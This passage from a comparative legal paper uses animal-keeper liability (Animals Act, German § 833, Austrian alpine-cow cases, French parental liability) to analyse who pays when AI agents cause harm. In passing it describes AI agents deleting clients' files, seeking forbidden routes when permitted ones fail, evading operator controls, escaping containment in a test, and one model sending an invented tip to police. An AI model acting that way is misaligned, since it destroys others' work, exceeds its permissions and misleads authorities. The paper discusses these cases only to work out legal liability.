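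Bowen's test also relies on the experience of mankind, which is much shorter for a newly released model than for elephants. A developer may have withdrawn the model before an appeal court decides whether it was dangerous. Legislators could instead publish a list of dangerous kinds, as the *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976* does for licensing, in a schedule that a minister can modify. Mayrhofer generally prefers statutory lists to judges' case-by-case decisions, because keepers and insurers know their legal position and experts can advise on what to include. She concedes that legislation often lags behind technology, and a list of AI models would need revising far more often than a list of animals.

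If an agent did belong to a dangerous class, neither its training nor human supervision would give its operator a defence under *Behrens*. This would be so even if the developer had taught the model to refuse harmful requests, much as a trainer can teach an elephant to walk calmly past a funfair booth.

### Krook's proposal to adapt the Animals Act

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests reworking the 1971 Act into a law for AI agents. His article is mainly about criminal law and agents that commit crimes by hiring people to do the physical work. He compares releasing an agent "into the wild" to letting loose a wild animal, with the user as its keeper. The agent might count as a dangerous species if it had known criminal features, lacked safeguards, or was an open-source model that nobody had tested by trying to provoke misbehaviour. A user who knew of the danger and lost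 control of the agent would be liable for the harm, whatever his state of mind.

Krook then raises an objection to his own plan. An agent may never have done anything dangerous before, and if it misbehaves randomly and sporadically, the user can hardly know about it in advance. He expects that in practice the test will depend on whether the danger was foreseeable, which would excuse many users, though he adds that in many cases the danger may well be known.

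The objection is weaker than he suggests, because he treats two separate rules as one. The keeper's knowledge matters under section 2(2), which covers animals outside the dangerous species. Under section 2(1), the keeper of a dangerous species is liable even if he sincerely believed that his tiger was harmless. A law that faithfully copied the Act could make the operator of a listed class of agents liable for the first harm an agent causes.

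*Mirvahedy* also answers part of the objection under section 2(2). A horse's panic is sporadic too, and the owners needed to know only that horses bolt when frightened, not that their own horses had ever done so. If operators know that agents sometimes look for a forbidden route when the permitted one fails, a court could treat that tendency as a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances. Krook's objection still holds for misbehaviour with no known pattern, which would fall outside the rule.

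### Whether one incident puts every operator on notice

A terrier's bite is very weak evidence about other terriers, but a break-in by one copy of a model is much stronger evidence about the other copies. Even so, the English rule depends on what each keeper knew. If hearsay still counts, as it did under the old law, an operator who read about the incident has the required knowledge, and one who missed the news does not. The developer may know of hundreds of incidents and be liable as a keeper while its customer is not.

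American law would reach further, because the keeper need only have had reason to know of the danger. A firm whose business is running agents would have little excuse for ignoring a safety report from its supplier, though an architecture practice might have a better one. The injured visitor in *McQuaker* similarly argued that a zoo, given its expertise, must be presumed to know the habits of camels. The Court of Appeal left the point open because the evidence showed no general tendency in camels to bite.

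The earlier incident must also have revealed the characteristic that caused the later harm. The invented murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police gives little warning that an agent will delete a client's drawings. The setting also matters, because an operator who uses a model with all its safeguards can argue that an incident involving a model without them revealed a different characteristic.

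Section 2(2) also may not cover a fault that every copy of a model shares. Its second condition requires a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances. If all copies are dangerous all the time, neither half of the condition is met. The victim would then have to show that the whole class is a dangerous species, or prove negligence.

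A rule based on actual knowledge also rewards operators who do not look. Suppose the architects' employee notices the agent trying to delete a shared folder and stops it. Because she has charge of the agent, her knowledge counts as the firm's, and the firm may be strictly liable the next time. If another firm's agent does the same thing but nobody reads the log, that firm does not know about it. A victim could still sue it for negligence in failing to look, but would have to prove the negligence. The American wording deals with this better, because a log full of warnings gives the firm reason to know even if nobody reads it.

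### Whether an update wipes the record

The architects' agent deletes a client's folder in March. The developer retrains the model in April, and in May the agent deletes the engineers' drawings. The architects may say that the retraining gave them a new agent with a clean record.

If the test is by kind, the update matters only if it moves the agent out of the dangerous class. Under the known-propensity test, the result should depend on whether the old tendency survived the update. If the May deletion has the same cause as the one in March, the architects knew of the tendency and merely believed that someone had fixed it. They are in the same position as the owner of a biting dog that comes back from the trainer and bites again. If the April training created an entirely new fault, the architects did not know of it.

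Treating every update as a new animal would be a mistake, because a developer that updates its model every week would never acquire a record. Treating the updated system as the same animal is less harsh than it looks, because an operator under strict liability pays only when harm occurs, so a repair that works still saves him money.

If the developer instead puts a separately trained model behind the same product name, the old model's incidents are about as useful for judging the new one as a previous dog's bites are for judging its successor. The operator may not have noticed the change, and the victim will need the developer's records to prove what carried over from the old model.

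Krook faces a related problem when he asks whether the law could punish AI agents themselves. A user could get around a punishment applied to a single running copy by opening a new chat window, and a punishment applied to the model would also affect copies that did nothing wrong. The second problem matters less for notice, because an operator whose own copy has behaved well is not punished by learning that the model is dangerous, and he can stop using it.

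### Dangerous activities and useful agents

OpenAI's July test resembles the reservoir in *Rylands* more closely than any ordinary use of AI. The company gathered models with hacking skills for its own purposes and failed to contain them. But the English rule protects land, so it would not help Hugging Face. Krook draws a similar comparison with chemical manufacturers, but uses it to argue for criminal offences covering developers whose agents escape control and endanger the public.

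Under the American test, Hugging Face would have trouble showing a risk of physical harm. The pedestrian who broke her hip could show that risk, but she would also have to show that pavement robots are highly dangerous even when operated carefully, and that they are not yet in common usage. The operator's best answer to a negligence claim is that no reasonable supervision could have prevented the accident. If that is true of serious accidents in general, his defence helps to prove that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

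The operators of most office agents will probably avoid strict liability because such agents are in common use. *Losee* suggests that courts may also spare the operator of a useful industrial machine that occasionally explodes. If they do, the victim bears the loss unless she can prove fault.

The German purpose test would favour businesses. The delivery robot and the architects' agent both serve a trade, so their operators could try to avoid liability by proving adequate supervision. A student who runs an agent at home for fun would be strictly liable. Mayrhofer's reasons only partly support this result. The public may well gain more from the delivery firm than from the student, but the firm also runs more machines among more strangers.

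Germany's Federal Court of Justice also denies strict liability if the animal merely carried out a person's will, as when somebody throws a cat at the victim or a horse does exactly what its rider orders, because the danger then didn't come from the animal. By analogy, an agent that deletes a folder because an employee told it to would be an ordinary tool, and the victim would need to prove the employee's fault. Mayrhofer agrees about the cat, which is just a projectile, but not about the horse, because she thinks strict liability should also spare the victim from having to find out who was in control. Her argument is at least as strong for software, because the operator usually has the instructions and the logs.

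Even in Germany, an animal's purpose matters only if the animal counts as domestic. In 1938 the country's former supreme court defined domestic animals as tame kinds that people breed and keep for lasting use, and that remain under their keeper's controlling influence through training and habit. A lion does not meet that definition, so its keeper cannot use careful supervision as a defence, however useful the lion is to his business. An agent that regularly evades its operator's controls would not meet it either.

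## How a supervision defence works where the law allows one

A supervision defence excuses the keeper of an animal or thing if he shows either that he supervised it properly (the *care limb*) or that the harm would have happened even with proper supervision (the *causation limb*). Even a careless keeper can therefore use the causation limb. If the judge is left in doubt on both limbs, the keeper is liable.

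### The statutory texts

The *German Civil Code* contains several defences of this kind, including those for keepers of working animals, people who mind an animal under a contract, employers, and people who supervise children. Each provision makes the defendant liable, then lifts the liability if he took proper care or if, in the words of the rule on animals, "the damage would also have occurred even if this care had been exercised". The provisions do not use the word "prove", but German courts require the defendant to prove an exception worded this way. The Swiss, Austrian and Italian provisions on animals expressly require him to provide proof.

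| Provision | When it applies | Care that excuses | Is he excused if care would have made no difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, § 833, second sentence | A domestic animal that serves its keeper's occupation, business or subsistence causes harm | Proper care in supervising the animal | Yes |
| Germany, § 834 | An animal harms a third party while someone has taken over its supervision from the keeper by contract | Proper care in supervising the animal | Yes |
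| Germany, § 831 | A person whom someone else uses to perform a task unlawfully causes harm while carrying it out | Proper care in selecting that person and, where the employer has to provide equipment or direct the work, in doing so | Yes |
| Germany, § 832 | A minor, or a person who needs supervision because of a mental or physical condition, unlawfully causes harm | Fulfilling the duty to supervise | Yes |
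| Switzerland, Code of Obligations, Article 56 | An animal causes harm | All the care in keeping and supervising it that the circumstances required | Yes |
| Austria, Civil Code, § 1320 | An animal causes harm | Providing the necessary custody or supervision | The text is silent |
| Italy, Civil Code, Article 2052 | An animal causes harm, even if it has strayed or escaped | None | No, only a fortuitous event excuses him |

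The German rule on employees applies only if the employee acted "unlawfully". Mayrhofer takes this to mean that the employee fell below the standard of care expected of the employer. If a delivery driver met that standard and still hit a cyclist, the employer doesn't need a supervision defence. The rule on working animals applies however the animal behaved, because the law sets no standard of conduct for animals.

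The kinds of care also differ. § 831 mentions selecting staff first, and directing their work only where the employer has to direct it. German lawyers once concluded that it did not require employers to monitor their staff, but they have given up that view. An employer must now select, instruct and monitor staff.

Austria's text does not mention the defence that the harm would have happened even with proper supervision, but its courts recognise a similar argument under the general law of damages. In 2019 the Austrian parliament added a paragraph on grazing, after a court ordered a farmer to pay for the death of a walker trampled by his cows. Farmers can now rely on recognised standards of animal husbandry to show what custody of their animals was necessary on alpine pastures. A legislature could refer to technical standards for AI agents in the same way, if they were specific enough to follow.

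The Italian rule also requires the keeper to prove something, but it is much harsher. He must prove a fortuitous event, which is something outside his control that he could neither foresee nor avoid, such as an earthquake that knocks down a sound stable. The victim's own behaviour can also qualify if it was unforeseeable enough. Proof that the keeper checked the stable every evening does not help him if the horse simply got out.

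### What the architects' logs would have to prove about care

None of these provisions covers software, but suppose a statute gave a supervision defence with both limbs to the architects whose agent deleted the engineers' drawings. Their log shows that the agent asked for approval at 14:02, an employee gave it at 14:03, and the agent then deleted the folders. This proves that there was a prompt and somebody clicked on it.

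If the court borrowed its idea of care from the rule on employees, the architects would have to prove a good deal more:

- *Selection.* They would need the results of any tests they ran on copied folders before they let the agent into the shared workspace, and a record of which of the developer's warnings they had read.
- *Instruction.* The court would want the exact wording of the task, including what "unused" meant, and the permissions the agent had on that day.
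- *Monitoring.* The architects would have to show what the employee saw on her screen, how long she looked at it, how many prompts she had already dealt with that morning and whether she had ever refused one.
- *Intervention.* They would also need to show how soon somebody noticed the deletion, and whether the drawings could still have been restored at that point.

An ordinary action log contains little of this, because it records what the agent did and the care limb mostly concerns what people decided, perhaps weeks earlier. The architects would need test reports, a history of the settings and a saved copy of the prompt as it appeared. If they kept none of these, they could fail on this limb even though they had been careful. The engineers could also ask who was able to edit the log after the accident.

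Records made before the accident can also help a judge assess what the defendant could have foreseen. Zech (2020), in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, an article on liability for AI, warns that judges are prone to hindsight bias. A judge who knows the outcome may overestimate how far the defendant could have foreseen it, and so demand more care than was reasonable at the time. Zech adds that courts usually know less about the risks of a new technology than the firms that develop it. A dated note explaining why the architects thought the shared workspace was safe would at least show the judge what the architects knew at the time.

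In a larger firm, the partners leave the agent's settings to an IT manager, which raises the further question of whose care counts. In older cases on employees, German courts excused a company that proved it had carefully selected, instructed and monitored the worker's manager, even if it proved nothing about the worker who did the harm. Critics objected that this favoured big companies. Mayrhofer defends the excuse because, on her view, the victim can then claim against the manager, who must prove that he took care with the worker. She accepts that the manager may have less money. The company also remains liable if it organised the chain of delegation badly, for instance by giving its managers no rules on supervision. The Federal Court of Justice left the point open in 1967, and a 1973 judgment suggests that it was moving away from the excuse.

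### What they would have to prove about causation

If the prompt listed two hundred folders without naming their owners, the architects will probably fail to prove they took care. They could still win by proving that a clear prompt would have led to the same deletion. Suppose the drawings were in a folder called "Old survey", which the architects had created and nobody had opened for three years. An attentive employee with a complete list might well have approved its removal. To prove this, the architects would need a log that preserved the folder's name, creator and date of last use, details the deletion itself may have erased.

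The court will also consider precautions other than a better prompt. Reasonable care may have required the architects to confine the agent to their own folders, and an agent with those limits could not have touched the drawings. The causation limb is therefore hardest to use when an easy precaution would certainly have worked. It is more useful for sudden accidents, such as the delivery robot that swerved too late for any supervisor to react.

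The architects might also run the agent again with clearer instructions, to see whether it still deletes the folder. One repetition would prove little, because an agent can act differently on the same input. If it deleted the folder in 97 runs out of 100, that would be strong evidence that better instructions would not have helped. If it did so in 60, an English judge might find that the deletion would more likely than not have happened anyway. A German judge probably would not accept this, because German civil courts generally require the judge to be convinced of a fact, not merely to think it more likely than not. The experiment is possible only if the developer still offers the same version of the model.

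German lawyers disagree about how closely the defendant's carelessness must be connected to the harm. Mayrhofer imagines an employer who should have noticed that a worker was prone to alcoholism. The worker then injures somebody while sober, through a lapse nobody could have foreseen. She would excuse the employer, just as a manufacturer that sells a car with bad brakes is not liable for an accident in which the brakes played no part. The Federal Court of Justice is stricter and holds that the weakness the employer carelessly overlooked need not be the one that led to the harm.

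The same disagreement could decide a case about an agent. Suppose the architects ignored a warning that their agent misreads dates, and it deleted the drawings because of a different fault that nobody knew about. The court's approach would probably make them pay, at least if a careful firm would have stopped using the agent after the warning. Mayrhofer's approach would excuse them, which fits better with the idea that people pay for their own carelessness. The court's approach has a practical advantage with software, because the victim does not have to argue about which fault in a model caused the deletion.

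### Why the keeper has to prove it

A person who claims damages normally has to prove the facts that justify them. Mayrhofer explains both this rule and its exceptions as ways to reduce the harm from mistaken judgments. She considers which party can get the evidence, which version of events is more likely, and which party would suffer more from a mistake.

In her view the ordinary rule rests mainly on the last of these. A defendant who wrongly has to pay loses money he already had, while a claimant who wrongly gets nothing misses out on money she never had. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, by a factor of 2.5 according to a textbook the paper cites. The argument is less convincing when the claimant has a broken hip, because she has already suffered a loss and the damages would only make up for it.

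For working animals, by contrast, Mayrhofer thinks the farmer should have to prove that he supervised the animal properly. He nearly always has better evidence of this than the victim. Likelihood favours neither side, because courts expect so much of keepers that a breach is fairly likely, but an animal can surprise even the most careful keeper. She therefore decides the question by comparing the consequences of a mistake. If the farmer bears the burden of proof, a careful farmer who cannot prove his care is in effect strictly liable. She finds this tolerable because the animal is a considerable danger, and the farmer controls it, profits from it, can insure against the harm and can often recover the cost through his prices. She thinks it is worse to leave the victim of a careless farmer without compensation.

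She argues that likelihood also supports the reversal for employees. The rule applies only after an employee has done something wrong in the course of the task, and this is some evidence that the employer chose or supervised him badly. Most German writers reject that argument and justify the reversal by the simpler point that an outsider cannot see inside the employer's organisation.

Judges sometimes reverse the burden of proof without a statute. In one German case, the claimant suffered damage because a tap was left running in a toilet that the defendant shared with another person. Nobody could establish which of them had left it on, and the Federal Court of Justice made the defendant prove that he was not at fault. Mayrhofer thinks this was justified only if he was more likely to have done it, for example because he used the toilet most of the time. She would let judges reverse the burden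 only if the defendant has the better evidence, his breach of duty probably caused the harm, and the consequences of a mistake are tolerable for him.

She is equally cautious about AI and would not extend the German provisions on employees, children or animals to people who use autonomous systems. An employer can judge an applicant by interviewing and observing him, without special training, but only an expert could assess an AI agent in a comparable way. Machines also make different mistakes from people, so an agent's mistake is weaker evidence that its user was careless. Applying only the rule on working animals would have an odd result too. The user of a useful agent would have to prove that he took care, while the victim of an agent used purely for fun would have to prove the user's fault, because German law imposes strict liability for pets but not for "luxury" agents.

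Mayrhofer would still allow judges to reverse the burden of proof where the user could control the agent's actions in the particular case. The more control the user had, the more likely it is that he could have prevented the harm. She cites German judgments that required a car wash operator and the user of a tile cleaner to prove that they were not at fault. She makes an allowance for systems whose decisions nobody can explain, since the user may then have no better access to the evidence than the victim.

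The architects' approval prompt and their power to stop the agent might well bring them within this rule. But the rule gives firms a reason to leave out controls, since without them the burden of proof could stay with the victim. The victim could argue that running an agent without controls is careless in itself, but she would have to prove it. It would be better to base the reversal of the burden on the control a careful operator would have kept.

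### Employers and parents who have no supervision excuse

English and American employers cannot use a supervision defence. If an employee carelessly injures somebody in the course of his work, the employer pays, however well it chose, trained and supervised him. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. The victim still has to prove that the employee committed a wrong, so she gets nothing under this rule if the employee was blameless.

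In 2012, in a case about abuse at a Catholic residential school, Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court listed the usual reasons for holding employers liable for their employees' wrongs. The employer is more likely than the employee to be able to pay and to have insurance. The employee was acting on the employer's behalf, probably as part of its business, and the employer created the risk by giving him the work. The employer will also have had some control over him. Only the last reason concerns supervision, and it rests on the employer's power to supervise, not on how well the employer used it.

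These reasons apply fairly well to a firm that uses an AI agent in its business. But an agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong. A court would instead have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. Mayrhofer thinks this comparison may work for a cleaning robot that replaces a human cleaner. It works badly for a self-driving car that reacts to data from distant vehicles, which no human driver could perceive.

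French parents had a supervision excuse for most of the twentieth century. The Civil Code makes them liable for harm done by a minor child who lives with them, unless they prove they could not prevent the act. Courts accepted evidence that they had brought the child up well and supervised him properly. Then a twelve-year-old named Bertrand, riding his bicycle, collided with a moped and injured its rider. His father argued that he should escape liability if he could prove he had not been at fault.

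On 19 February 1997 the Cour de cassation rejected this argument. It held that only *force majeure* or the victim's own fault could excuse the father, and that the lower court did not have to look for a failure of supervision. *Force majeure* means an event that a person can neither foresee nor resist, so the French rule is now close to the Italian rule on animals.

In *Bertrand*, the court gave hardly any reasons beyond the rule itself, as was usual for it. French commentators generally attribute the rule to a wish to guarantee compensation, at a time when most families had household insurance that covered accidents caused by their children. The court had also been making other supervisors liable. In 1991 it held a centre for people with mental disabilities liable for a forest fire that one of its residents had started.

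Parliament had not changed the relevant words of the Code. Parents may still prove that they could not prevent the act, but the court now reads that phrase much more narrowly. If a statute on AI excused operators who "could not have prevented" the harm, courts could read those words just as narrowly. The drafters would do better to state whether proof of reasonable care is enough.

### New York lets victims sue careless dog owners

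New York moved in the other direction and made the keeper's care matter more. Its highest court had held in *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006) that the owner of a domestic animal was strictly liable if he knew or should have known of its vicious propensities, and otherwise not liable at all. Under that rule, a carpenter who was charged by a breeding bull while repairing a dairy barn could not recover for negligence, even though nobody had warned him that the bull was loose there.

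In December 2018 a postal carrier, Rebecca Flanders, delivered a package to the home of Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow. As Mr Goodfellow opened the door, their dog, which weighed about 70 pounds, slipped past him and bit her in the shoulder. She needed several operations. The owners denied knowing that the dog was aggressive, but two other postal workers stated that it used to snarl and throw itself against the windows when they came to the house. The lower courts dismissed her claims for strict liability and negligence.

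The New York Court of Appeals, in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), unanimously revived both. On strict liability, it held that a jury could find that the owners should have known about the dog. On negligence, it overruled *Bard*. The court gave three main reasons:

- The old rule conflicted with the general principle that people must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It also gave owners little reason to find out what their animals were like. By 2015 some 36 states recognised negligence claims for harm done by animals.
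- Exceptions had made the rule unpredictable. A driver who hit a wandering cow could sue its owner for negligence, but someone injured by a wandering dog could not. Veterinary clinics could be liable in negligence for animals in their care.
- The results were sometimes unfair. In one case, a dog dragged a metal bicycle rack into a busy street, where it hit the claimant. The lower court felt bound by *Bard* to reject the negligence claim and called that outcome "most unsatisfactory".

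A victim in New York can now claim in strict liability, in negligence or in both. This differs from the German supervision defence because a victim who claims in negligence has to prove that the owner was careless. Good supervision also does not excuse an owner who knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous. The change matters most for animals with no record of dangerous behaviour, whose owners were previously not liable even if they were careless.

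The New York Court of Appeals sent the negligence claim against the Goodfellows back to the trial court without deciding whether they had been careless, because the lower courts had not examined the evidence on that question.

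## What courts accept as adequate supervision of animals, children and employees

Judges have decided case by case how high a fence must be or how often a parent must check on a child, since the statutes that excuse careful supervisors do not specify such details. The most detailed judgments come from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, because defendants there have to prove that they took care.

### The cows that killed a hiker in Tyrol

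On 28 July 2014 a woman was walking her terrier down a side valley in Tyrol, on a public road through an alpine pasture. The pasture held a farmer's suckler cows, which raise their own calves and defend them more fiercely than dairy cows do. She passed the herd quietly, one or two metres from the nearest cow, with the dog's lead fastened round her waist. The cows came after her from behind, surrounded her and killed her before she could free herself from the lead.

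Her widower and son sued the farmer, who had put up a sign telling walkers to keep their distance and warning that anyone who brought a dog did so at their own risk. In Austria, such a sign is often enough. Courts there start from the premise that cows are generally no danger to people, so they do not normally expect farmers to fence off paths through alpine pasture.

Austria's Supreme Court nevertheless let a judgment against the farmer stand in OGH (2020). He knew that his cows had been unusually aggressive towards dogs that year. The attack happened on the part of the pasture where walkers and cows met most often, near an inn that had 50 to 100 guests at a time on fine days. An electric fence along the 500 metres of road there would have cost €218.80 a year in materials and taken at most two days to put up. It would have prevented the attack without disturbing the grazing, and the farmer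 already used fences elsewhere on the pasture for his own purposes.

The cows had attacked another walker and her dog about half an hour earlier. Without that incident, the woman could have walked past unharmed. Nobody established whether the farmer had heard about the earlier attack, but the court did not treat this as decisive because he already knew how the herd reacted to dogs.

The sign did not excuse the farmer, but it helped to halve the damages he owed the family. The courts considered the woman as much to blame as he was, because she had walked past the sign, gone close to the herd, stopped watching it and tied herself to her dog, the animal the cows were most likely to attack.

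The Supreme Court has dealt with several similar attacks by suckler cows:

| Animals | What the farmer knew | What he had done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highland cattle | They fled or attacked if people came within 10 metres, or 30 metres after calving | Let them roam freely | Liable |
| Aubrac cows, 2007 | An earlier incident | Gave no adequate warning | Liable |
| Pinzgauer cows, 2013 | No earlier attack, and a calm herd | Took no special precautions | Excused |
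| Suckler cows, 2015 | The cows had hurt a walker with a dog a year before | Put signs at both entrances | Excused |
| Tyrolean Grey cows, 2020 | Unusual aggression towards dogs that year | Put up signs | Liable for half |
| Simmental cows, 2025 | No earlier attack | Put a sign in two languages at the start of the path | Excused |

The farmers in the 2015 and 2020 cases both knew of the danger and relied on signs. The main difference was that the attack in the 2015 case happened on a farm track with little traffic, while the one in the 2020 case happened beside a popular inn. The comparison has limits, because in such cases the Supreme Court decides only whether the lower court's view was tenable. A stricter lower court might have held the 2015 farmer liable without being overruled.

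In the latest case, OGH (2025), a cow attacked a couple who tried to walk past her on a little-used track. The farmer had worked with cattle since he was fifteen, and none of his cows had attacked a walker before. The woman argued that the warning sign should have stated how far away to stay, but the court thought that was too much to require of him.

### Fences and gates beside roads

More often, the animal gets onto a road and causes a crash. According to headnotes from Austria's Supreme Court (OGH), a one-metre fence is generally enough for a cattle pasture, but 80 to 90 centimetres is too low beside a busy road.

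A fence can be adequate even if animals can escape through it. In OGH (1972), cows broke through an electric fence near a main road and damaged a car that had already stopped, but the court still considered the fence adequate. The court also excused the keeper in OGH (1969), where a neighbour's unattended cattle tore down a proper fence and one of the keeper's animals ended up on a railway line.

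German judges have been more demanding. In October 2006 five young cattle broke out of a farmer's small paddock in northern Germany, and one reached a road and collided with a car. An expert testified that a panicked animal can break through even a perfect fence. The appeal court therefore excused the farmer on causation grounds, without deciding whether his fence posts were sound.

The Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 30 June 2009, in a ruling reproduced by the German accident insurers' association, DGUV (2009). The appeal court had considered only the fence. The same expert had said that a frightened herd usually gallops until it calms down, and this paddock may have been too small for that. The escaped heifer was two years old and pregnant, and the farmer himself said that younger cattle scare more easily. The appeal court should have asked whether it was careless to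 leave her there for a week.

The court also had to consider what happened after the breakout, because a keeper who loses control of his animals must still do what is necessary to prevent an accident. The farmer had not called the police, who might have secured the nearby roads. He did not need to know which way the heifer had run before calling them. The ruling makes the causation limb much harder to use, because a keeper has to show that none of the precautions he should have taken, including those after the escape, would have prevented the accident.

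The BGH returned to the subject in *Tierhalterhaftung* (2017). A minibus had hit one of two horses standing on a road before dawn. Their paddock was 250 to 300 metres from the road and several kilometres from their owner's home, and its fence was electric tape on wooden posts. The lower courts accepted an expert's opinion that this was enough if the current was on and the owner had checked it.

The Federal Court sent the case back because the lower courts had ignored a fencing guide from the Bavarian agriculture ministry. For a pasture in that position, the guide recommended a solid fence, with electric tape only as reinforcement. The posts were also much thinner and shorter than they should have been, and one had snapped. The court said that a keeper does not have to prevent every conceivable danger, but does have to explain why he fell short of official advice on exactly this risk. This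 keeper may not have been entitled to the defence at all, because his horse breeding had only ever lost money and the court doubted that it was a business.

A weak gate can make an otherwise sound enclosure inadequate. *Sichere Weidezäune*, a guide to safe pasture fencing from Germany's Federal Office for Agriculture and Food, describes a pasture with three live steel wires and a gate made of two sagging plastic ones. A cow got out through the gate and a car hit her. A court in Chemnitz found the enclosure defective in 2006, although the driver had to bear a substantial share of the cost for speeding.

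Keepers must also allow for other people's ordinary mistakes, such as opening a door. In OGH (1960), a farmer let his dog run loose in a closed farmyard. The court held that this was not proper custody, because visitors or the farm's own children might open the door and let the dog out onto the street. It did not require anyone to have done so on purpose.

### How often, and how, to check a fence

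In OGH (1979), the Supreme Court excused a farmer whose two cows had escaped through an electric fence one night in August 1973, after which a motorcyclist hit one of them. About six hours earlier, the farmer had checked the power unit in his barn, and its indicators showed that both the unit and the fence were working. An appeal court had held him liable. The Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to walk along the wire, because the current made the fence effective and the control device had confirmed that it was on. It reasoned that requiring more would make it almost impossible to keep cattle.

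A remote check works only if it measures the right thing. In a case a Dresden court decided in 2013, a newborn calf slipped under an electric fence onto a footpath. Two elderly walkers stopped to look at it, and its mother broke through the fence and threw the walkers into the bushes. The fence's power unit worked, but the wires ran through dense undergrowth, which had drained the current into the ground for months. The keeper had no voltmeter and so never noticed. The court held her liable because of this and because the fence had two wires where official guidance called for three.

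A keeper in Saxony won a similar dispute in 2012 because he had kept a diary of his fence voltages. His cows had escaped at night and damaged a car, whose owner doubted that the fence had carried enough voltage. The diary contained handwritten daily voltmeter readings for each pasture, including 5.1 kilovolts for the one the cows had escaped from. The court-appointed expert judged the diary authentic, and the court in Aue dismissed the claim.

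The BLE guide recommends such a diary to every keeper. It also notes that German animal welfare rules require someone responsible for the animals to look at them at least once a day. An alarm that reports a broken circuit can help but does not replace the visit. One visit a day may not be enough in the first days on a new pasture, when the animals fight over rank, or during calving.

### Usual care and necessary care

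In England, according to Mulheron, a keeper who followed a practice commonly accepted among people who manage such animals will generally defeat a negligence claim. German law is similar. The BGH requires the precautions that are generally customary and that people consider sufficient.

The Swiss Federal Court, the Bundesgericht, has rejected that standard. In an old case about a horse that a farmhand was leading, it held that "usual" care is not enough and that the keeper must take all the care the particular circumstances require. The keeper lost because he had not taken that care himself, so the court did not have to decide whether he also had to prove that his farmhand was careful.

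The standard of "all the care required" has sometimes proved much less strict in practice than it sounds. In *BGE 86 II 13*, the Swiss Federal Court held that one person was enough to drive ten cattle along a road in the canton of Glarus, although other farmers sometimes used two or more attendants for a herd of that size and a local criminal court thought a second one necessary. The standard evidently does not require the most cautious practice anyone has adopted.

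Swiss courts also consider what is near the enclosure. The farm-safety organisation BUL tells farmers to expect to be asked after a breakout whether they took account of a nearby railway line or main road.

Under Swiss law, even a careless animal keeper is not liable if proper care would not have prevented the harm. Beobachter's *Wenn Tiere durchgehen* (2020) describes the case of a man it calls Enrico Matter. An accident involving a horse left him half paralysed and completely unable to work. The court found that the horse's keeper had been careless, yet Matter lost at every level up to the Federal Court. The result may be logically sound, but it is hard on a victim who had shown that the keeper did something wrong.

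### The person in charge

Supervision is of little use if the supervisor cannot do the job. Two drovers were too few to keep a column of 48 cattle on the correct side of the road, according to headnotes collected under OGH (1973). Supervision was also inadequate in another of those cases, where an 85-year-old man drove eight cows along a main road alone and did nothing to keep them off the left-hand side.

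Age alone does not decide whether supervision was adequate. In the English case of *Addis v Campbell*, the 86-year-old owner of a bull mastiff fell into a river while crossing on stepping stones. After others rescued him, his excited dog bounded out of the water and knocked down another walker, who was seriously injured. The claimants argued that he should have put the dog back on its lead. The court disagreed because everyone who knew the dog described it as docile and he had no reason to expect an accident.

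Austrian law is stricter when a supervisor fails through no fault of his own. In one case, a man lost control of a horse-drawn carriage because of a health problem. The Supreme Court (OGH) held him liable as keeper because the test is whether the animal received the objectively necessary care, not whether its keeper was personally to blame. A firm could also be held liable if the only person supervising its autonomous system fainted on duty.

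A competent supervisor can also face an impossible task. In a German case from 2015, an employer told an employee to move young cattle between pens alone, contrary to the accident insurer's advice. The gate between the pens lacked the usual quick latch. The lead animal turned round, knocked the employee down and escaped with the rest of the herd onto a high-speed railway line, where a train hit them. The railway company sued both the employee and the employer. The BLE guide presents the employee as cleared of blame, though the case ended in a settlement.

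### Children who play outdoors or go online

German parents have a supervision defence too. In March 2009 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on two claims over children, aged about five and a half and seven and a half, who had scratched parked cars.

The court accepted that a normally developed child of five may play outdoors, for example on a playground, without constant supervision, but somebody must check on the child every 15 to 30 minutes. By the age of seven or eight, parents usually need only a general idea of what the child is doing. The required supervision also depends on the child's character and the surroundings, and parents who know that their son likes to play with fire have to watch him much more closely.

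A child can scratch a car in a few seconds, so a check every half hour cannot prevent it, and the court did not expect it to. German law also requires parents to respect a child's growing ability and need to act independently, and children cannot learn to do so under constant observation. This reason for allowing gaps in supervision does not apply to animals or machines, whose keepers have no comparable duty to let them practise.

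For older children, instruction can replace monitoring. In 2012 the same court decided a claim by music companies against the parents of a 13-year-old who had shared hundreds of recordings on the internet. The parents had told him that this was forbidden. He was a normally developed boy who generally obeyed their basic rules, and they had no specific sign that he was breaking this one. The court held that they did not have to inspect his computer or block part of his internet access unless they discovered a reason for suspicion.

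### Selecting, instructing and monitoring employees

How much a German employer must prove about selecting, instructing and monitoring an employee depends on the work. Courts have been especially strict about professional drivers. They have expected employers to check regularly how a driver drives, sometimes without warning, even if the driver has a valid licence and has gone years without an accident.

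Under the older decisions that accepted proof of care over a manager, a haulage company could win with evidence about its depot manager and none about the driver who hit the claimant. A small firm whose owner hired the driver himself would have lost without evidence about the driver.

Swiss courts examine how an employer organised the work as well as how it supervised its staff. In a 1984 Federal Court case, a lifting loop on a concrete manhole frame gave way, and the frame fell and injured a worker. The court held that careful selection, instruction and monitoring of the factory's staff did not excuse the manufacturer. It also had to organise the work suitably, either by inspecting the finished frames or by choosing a design that practically ruled out the defect. If inspection was impossible or too expensive, the firm had to find a safer design.

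American law puts the burden of proof on the victim, but its cases on careless hiring help show how much care an employer must take in selecting staff. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1983), a company hired a man to manage a block of flats and gave him a pass key, which he used to enter a tenant's flat and rape her. The company had done little to check his past, which included a conviction for armed robbery. The court upheld the verdict against the company, reasoning that the amount of checking required depends on the access that comes with the job. An employer need not investigate every applicant's criminal record, but it must enquire more about someone who will have a key to strangers' homes than about a gardener.

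### The safe harbour for American brokers

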